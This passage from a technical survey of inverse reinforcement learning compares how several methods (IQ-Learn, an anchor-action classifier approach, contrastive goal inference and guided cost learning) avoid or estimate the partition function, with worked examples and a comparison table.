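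A test on points in a plane, with data in eight clusters and a five-step sampler, shows why the entropy term matters. Without it, the generated points were about as close to the data as with the best setting (a distance of 0.074 compared with 0.068). But the energy function separated data from random points much less well, scoring 0.71 instead of 0.90, where the best possible score is about 0.91. A good sampler can therefore come with a poor energy function, just as the almond-pouring controller came with a poor cost. On images, the method produced high-quality samples in as few as four or ten steps. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a more recent paper in the same area.

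### Normalising over the actions in one state

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the partition function over trajectories by learning only the soft Q-function. The policy and the reward both follow from it:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)].

V(s) is the logarithm of a partition function for a single decision. If a state has two actions with Q-values of 2 and 0, then V is log(e² + 1) ≈ 2.13, and the actions have probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the first action leads to a state with a value of 1 and γ is 0.9, the reward for that action is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1.

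Any choice of Q gives a policy that is already optimal for the reward that the same Q implies. There is no inner control problem to solve and no separate discriminator to train. One version of the objective, rearranged, is to maximise

E_demo[log π(a | s)] − (1/(4α)) · E_demo[r(s, a)²],

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is exactly what behaviour cloning maximises. The second penalises large rewards, and it is the only place where the dynamics matter, because r contains the value of the next state. A Q-function that copies the demonstrated actions but gives neighbouring states wildly different values therefore scores badly.

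Normalising is easy when there are few discrete actions. An Atari game has at most 18, so V(s) is the logarithm of a sum of at most 18 terms. The program can compute it exactly in every state it visits, without samples or weights.

The plate task has seven continuous torques, so the sum becomes a seven-dimensional integral in every state. Even a coarse grid of ten levels per torque has 10 million points. Garg and colleagues therefore train a separate policy with SAC and use the bound

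V(s) ≥ E_π[Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)],

whose error is the KL divergence from the separate policy to the one that Q implies. Guided cost learning's controller maximises the same kind of bound over 700 torques at once. If a Gaussian policy's mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation in each torque, the error is 0.035 for one state. Such errors can add up over later states, but the algorithm never has to multiply hundreds of densities to compute a weight.

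With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn matched or nearly matched the expert on five simulated robots. On the Humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert. Other researchers have found its training less stable. Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce some of these scores and copied two of them from the original paper.

The recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones on the Hopper. This correlation doesn't make them reusable, because they are computed from values that depend on the dynamics. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Zeng and colleagues confirmed it on the Ant with disabled legs, where a policy trained on IQ-Learn's reward scored −1, compared with 188 for ML-IRL.

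### Estimating the policy first

A later method also relies on normalisation within each state but aims at the reward itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first fits the demonstrators' policy with an ordinary classifier, whose outputs already add up to one. It then needs an assumption to single out one reward among the many that explain the same behaviour. The simplest is an anchor action a₀ with a known reward, say zero in every state. In the maximum-entropy model, the values then satisfy

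V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ · E[V(s′) | s, a₀].

Everything on the right except V is known or can be estimated from data, so a few regressions are enough to find V. The reward is then

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′) | s, a].

The method's finite-data guarantees separate the error in the policy from the error in Q, and extend to large action spaces and to assumptions other than an anchor action. A likely weakness of using an anchor action is that the demonstrators may rarely take it. For example, a person guiding a plate almost never lets the arm go limp, so log π(a₀ | s) would be estimated from very little data.

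Another way to avoid estimating Z is to restrict the possible rewards. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) considers only rewards that correspond to goals, and infers the goal from a demonstration. Each goal has its own Z, which matters because a high reward under a goal is weak evidence for that goal if almost any behaviour would satisfy it. Instead of estimating Z, the method trains a network to predict the probable goals from a trajectory.

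For language models, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns a discriminator-based reward from selected features of whole responses, without a partition function or a free-form cost. People can inspect this reward, but it cannot capture behaviour that the features leave out.

### Samples, bias and reusable costs

| | Keep the weights | Average fresh samples without weights | Normalise over actions |
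|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | Can reuse old runs, but the number grows rapidly with the mismatch between sampler and model | New runs as the cost changes | Can learn from demonstrations alone; the policy's own runs are optional |
| Main source of bias | Too few samples | A policy that lags behind the cost | None from sampling with few discrete actions; an imperfect policy with continuous ones |
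| Effect of more samples from the same policy | Bias shrinks | Bias stays | Not applicable to an exact sum |
| Evidence of a reusable cost | Wu and colleagues trained a new model on the frozen reward | ML-IRL's reward gave 59% of the true reward's score on the disabled Ant | IQ-Learn's reward failed on the disabled Ant |

The tests in the last row are very different, and their results do not depend only on how each method treats Z. For example, ML-IRL's reward transferred partly because it depended only on the state, while IQ-Learn's reward also depended on the action and the dynamics.

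For a physical robot, the choice between weighted and unweighted samples depends mostly on how much time and effort each run takes. Methods without weights must either collect new runs far more often than guided cost learning did or use a biased gradient.

The direct evidence that weights improve the result is mixed. Ghanem and colleagues found that they made no visible difference. Wu and colleagues compared importance weights with extra policy updates as ways to keep the samples representative, and the weights did better on all their mathematics benchmarks. These results are compatible because the samplers differed. Ghanem and colleagues' sampler planned afresh for the current cost. Wu and colleagues' sampler was a language model trained mainly for correct answers, and extra training towards that different objective does not bring the samples closer to the distribution that the reward defines.
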